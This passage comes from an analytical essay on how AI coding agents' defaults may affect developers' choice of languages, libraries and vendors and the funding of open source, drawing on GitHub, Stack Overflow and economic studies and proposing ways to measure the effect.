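The two explanations also overlap. Suppose an agent picks Next.js for the tool library's website and runs the setup command. The project uses TypeScript because the framework's makers made it the default. The model's choice of framework has affected the language only if the developer would otherwise have used a framework with a different default.

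GitHub has an interest in this story because its owner, Microsoft, created TypeScript. GitHub's Octoverse report is worded more cautiously than the title of Griffiths's article. It describes "correlations" between the spread of AI tools and changes in language preferences, which is fair given the evidence.

Python complicates a simple account of model influence because it was the most common default in Twist and colleagues' language tests, yet lost its lead in GitHub contributors to TypeScript. But the margin was only about 42,000 contributors, or less than 2%, and Python still grew much faster than GitHub as a whole. Python also had far more new repositories than TypeScript, which came third. New repositories are probably a better measure than contributors of what people use to start projects.

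Demand for AI software explains some of Python's growth. According to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*, nearly half of new AI projects used mainly Python. But these Python projects, about 582,000 in total, made up only 6% of all new Python repositories. The true share could be higher because GitHub's labels may miss many AI projects.

### What the 2026 rankings add

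The top ten technologies in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey were mostly the same as the year before. JavaScript led with 62% of respondents, followed by SQL, HTML/CSS and Python at about 58% each. Rust rose to twelfth place, which Stack Overflow tentatively links to a White House memo about memory safety.

The TIOBE index moved the other way. *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026) reports that Rust dropped out of the top ten in November and Go returned, while Python stayed first. Stack Overflow asks developers what they use, whereas TIOBE relies on search engine results. Neither ranking separates new projects from existing ones, so a change in Rust's position is weak evidence of models' influence.

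Models could also have considerable influence on language choice even if the top ten stays stable, because most developers work on code whose language was chosen years ago. Suppose new projects account for a fifth of all work, and models change the language in 12 of every 100 new projects. Only about 2.4% of all work would then be in a different language, and some of those changes would cancel out. Models could have a large effect on new projects for a year or two before any ranking changed.

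Counting code instead of people would create another problem if agents produce much of the recent growth in commits, because a language's share of commits would then depend heavily on how busy its users' agents are. GitHub's engineers recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Outside researchers also now have to look up languages separately, because GitHub removed the language field from its public activity records in October 2025, according to guenhter's *GitHub Language Trends*.

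In Robbes and colleagues' breakdown of agent use by language, TypeScript accounts for 21% of older projects and 31% of new ones. Rust's share rises from 5% to 11%, while Java's falls from 3% to under 1%. Shell, the language of short scripts that run other programs, has the largest relative increase, from 8% to 18%.

The shell figure fits Griffiths's claim that, because AI has taken over the tedious part, people now write scripts they used to avoid. But agents run many commands themselves and may leave behind scripts that no developer asked for. The figures also lack a comparison with new projects started without agents, where Rust might have gained just as much.

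### Studies with stronger designs

Researchers can improve on rankings by looking for a sudden change around the date when a tool appeared, a method called *interrupted time series*. They estimate the earlier trend, extend it past that date and compare it with what happened. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) applies this method to new packages and downloads at the main public collections of reusable code for languages including JavaScript, Python, Rust and Ruby. The estimates differ greatly between collections.

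Such a study can detect a break in growth, but anything else that happened at the same time could have caused it. Downloads are also a poor measure of decisions, because an agent that sets up the tool library's service afresh for every test may download the same package fifty times in an afternoon. And a rise in downloads across all Python packages doesn't show whether models moved people from one Python library to another. Researchers would have to compare rival libraries to find that out.

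Tracking individual developers gives more direct evidence of their decisions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) follows people on GitHub before and after their first commit written with Claude Code. Beforehand, they worked in an average of 0.90 programming languages a month. In the month they adopted the agent, that number rose by 2.53. The increase shrank to 1.23 a month later and 0.69 the month after that, then approached zero within the year.

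They also tried more languages for the first time, with 1.19 extra new languages in the adoption month compared with a usual 0.31. Some of this increase comes from how the study defines adoption, because the first commit with Claude often introduces a new language by itself. About two-thirds of the increase remains without that language.

These results make it less likely that agents confine developers to one familiar language. But an average below one means that developers recorded no language in many earlier months, whereas the adoption month always contains at least one commit. Some people may also have installed Claude Code because they were about to start something unfamiliar. If everyone branches out into TypeScript and shell, developers as a group become more alike even though each uses more languages.

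In 2023, Italy temporarily lost access to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares open-source developers there with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. Developers in Italy didn't choose to stop using the tool, so a difference that appeared at that moment is more likely to be an effect of losing it than to reflect who chooses to use it.

The study examines productivity, knowledge sharing and skill learning. The same method could test whether Italian developers started projects in different programming languages during those weeks, but it would probably miss slow changes. Few people start a project in any given month, and developers who had already learned a framework with ChatGPT's help would still know it. The result would also apply to a 2023 chatbot, not to an agent that installs packages itself.

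### Newer tools, old versions and powerful vendors

The most direct worry about uniform defaults is that developers will overlook newer or better tools. Tests of older models give this some support, since the models often used Flask even though interest in FastAPI was growing faster. But new tools have continued to spread. uv, a recent tool for installing Python packages, was one of GitHub's fastest-growing open-source projects in 2025. Typst, a young alternative to the typesetting system LaTeX, more than doubled its number of developers to over 3,600.

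These successes do not settle Chidlow's argument, because both tools might have grown faster without models. Lists of fast-growing projects also leave out good tools that nobody noticed. Willison's success with brand-new libraries does little to help developers who have never heard of those libraries.

Models could also cause harm by recommending outdated or insecure versions of libraries. This is plausible because a model's training data contains many old examples and no warnings published after its cutoff. In one of the videos that Sarkar and Drosos studied, a model wrote documentation for an old version of Next.js. However, an agent that installs a package without naming a version will usually get a recent one, even if the model learned from older examples.

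The security figures in GitHub's report concern a different problem, faulty access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. GitHub's automatic checker found it in more than 151,000 repositories in 2025. GitHub says vibe coding sometimes produces pages that look right but lack the necessary checks. If the tool library's service had this fault, one member could cancel another's booking even if all its software libraries were up to date. The count also includes code that people wrote, so it does not measure how much AI contributed.

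Defaults could also give a few companies more power. If agents usually choose Stripe for payments and Vercel for hosting websites, a rival has to persuade developers to override a choice they may not have noticed. A change to one popular agent can also reach a large share of the developers who use coding agents. In Stack Overflow's survey, 66% of these developers used Claude Code and 59% used GitHub Copilot.

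Some developers no longer choose the model either. In *GitHub Universe*, Constantin (2026) describes Copilot Fusion, a system that decides which model or mix of models handles each step of a task. Because different models pick different products, a company that controls this routing could affect which vendors gain customers, even without intending to.

The evidence that models' defaults give vendors market power is still indirect. Tests have found that models concentrate their choices on a few vendors and are biased towards their makers' own services, but the tests measure a vendor's share of responses, not its share of customers. Stripe, for example, was already popular before coding agents existed. To show that defaults had increased Stripe's market power, researchers would need to find that it gained customers because of them and could then charge more or offer worse terms without losing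 those customers.

### Less support for open-source projects

A project can also lose visitors and revenue even when models choose it often. Tailwind, the styling toolkit that appeared often in Chidlow's test apps, is free, and its makers earn money from some visitors to its website. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, report that Tailwind's weekly downloads have risen steadily while public questions about it have declined. Its creator says that visits to the documentation are down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80%.

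Revenue probably fell because an agent can add Tailwind to a website without the developer ever seeing the page that advertises the paid products. Competition from free alternatives could account for some of the loss. One company's experience may not be typical, but it shows that a tool can be a default choice without earning its maker a living.

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what might happen if this became common. In it, programmers pay to develop a project before they know how good it will be, then release it as open source only if enough users will reward them, for example with paid work or a better reputation. Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through an AI tool.

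AI makes software easier to build by helping programmers reuse existing packages, and this encourages new projects. But it also reduces the reward per user, because only direct users reward the programmer. If 70% of use goes through AI, the reward per user falls by 70%.

The researchers consider a short run, in which only programmers benefit from AI and users still deal with projects directly, and a long run, in which users have switched too. Their formulas give these changes for 70% AI use and their preferred values:

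| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages released | No change | −70% |
| Average quality | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

At that level of AI use, development costs fall by about 12%. Programmers would keep starting as many projects as before only if their reward per user fell by no more than 11%. If projects depended entirely on income from users, people using AI would have to contribute at least 84% as much as direct users. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could pay projects according to use, much as Spotify pays for music.

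These results depend heavily on the assumption that reward comes from direct contact. Many large projects receive money from companies or foundations, which may not care how people use the software. The model also holds the number of users fixed. If AI doubled that number, 70% AI use would leave 60 direct users for every 100 before, so total rewards would fall by 40% instead of 70%. No estimate exists of how easily users switch between open-source packages, so the researchers used a figure from a study of video games.

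In the model, users pick a package before deciding whether to use AI, so AI never changes which package they pick. The model therefore explains how open source might shrink, but not whether AI's defaults would shift users from FastAPI to Flask.

One part of the argument has firmer evidence. A study that Koren and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Maintainers may also get more unhelpful contact. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, which volunteers had to spend hours checking.

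### Models trained on other models' code

Public code increasingly contains the choices of earlier models. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote about 29% to 30% of the Python functions that American contributors published on GitHub by the end of 2024. Training new models on this code could reinforce the loop that Ong describes, especially because the code doesn't show whether anyone considered an alternative.

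So far, models have not always repeated their predecessors' choices. Claude, for example, switched from one database library to another. Companies can also select training code that passes tests, or reward a model for writing working programs regardless of which library they use. This should help remove broken code, but it would not catch a working program with a poorly chosen database. The share of model-written code therefore strongly suggests that the loop could operate, but it is only weak evidence that the loop has made choices worse.

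### What developers gain from using the same tools

Some uniformity is useful because common tools make it easier to find the next maintainer and tend to have more documentation and more people looking for faults. GitHub found that 47 of its 50 top open-source projects either used a standard set of automated security checks or had independent scans. It gave no figure for obscure projects, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Uniformity also carries a risk, since a flaw in a common library can affect many programs at once.

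Agents may benefit as well. GitHub advises teams to settle on a structure before they generate much code, because models follow established patterns better than they invent them. GitHub is a vendor, but its advice agrees with experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which agents almost always copied the conventions they found. This evidence supports consistency within a project more than using the same framework for every project.

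Types have a similar benefit. TypeScript's type checker catches the same mistakes whether the developer, the framework or a model chose the language. If models moved people from JavaScript to TypeScript, many of those people may be better off, even if they never deliberately chose it.

Koren and colleagues' economic model assumes that users gain from variety but includes no gain from using what everyone else uses, so it can't be used to weigh these benefits fairly. Attention to open-source projects was also uneven before agents arrived. In their data, only about 10 million of 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star. It also matters what people standardise on. Many companies offer PostgreSQL, so developers can move a database from one host to another. A service that only one company provides is harder to leave.

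### Separating a model's influence from ordinary popularity

When a model's default library is also popular, it is hard to tell whether the model made the library popular or the library's popularity made it the default. Changes in a model's defaults can help separate the two effects. For example, when Claude's default database library changed from Prisma to Drizzle, researchers could have compared the libraries used in new Claude Code and Codex projects before and after the change.

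Suppose that Drizzle's share rose from 20% to 45% in the Claude projects and from 20% to 28% in the Codex projects. The 8-point rise in the Codex projects would estimate ordinary growth, and the other 17 points of the rise in the Claude projects would be the likely effect of Claude's new default. If Drizzle's share had risen by 8 points in both groups, the new default would have had little effect. Researchers would have to check that Codex's own defaults had stayed the same and that the two groups had followed similar trends before Claude's default changed.

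Training cutoffs could provide another test. Researchers could compare libraries released shortly before a model's cutoff with similar ones released shortly after, and track how many new projects used each. A gap that appeared only among projects built with that model would support Chidlow's argument. If web search makes up for missing training data, the gap should be smaller where agents search the web.

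Both tests would be much better if researchers had the developers' prompts and standing instructions, to distinguish models' default choices from developers' requests. Researchers would need to ask developers who requested Drizzle why they did. They would also need to count new projects separately from old ones, and to separate installations by people or agents from automatic downloads during testing.

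The companies that run coding agents could test most directly whether models' choices change which technologies developers use. When a prompt doesn't specify a database and several would work, an agent could pick one at random, tell the developer, and record whether the developer kept it. If most developers still used their assigned database six months later, whichever one it was, the agent's choice would have caused the differences in which databases they used. A system like Copilot Fusion could run a similar test by randomly choosing which of several suitable models starts each new project, then comparing the technologies still in use after a year.
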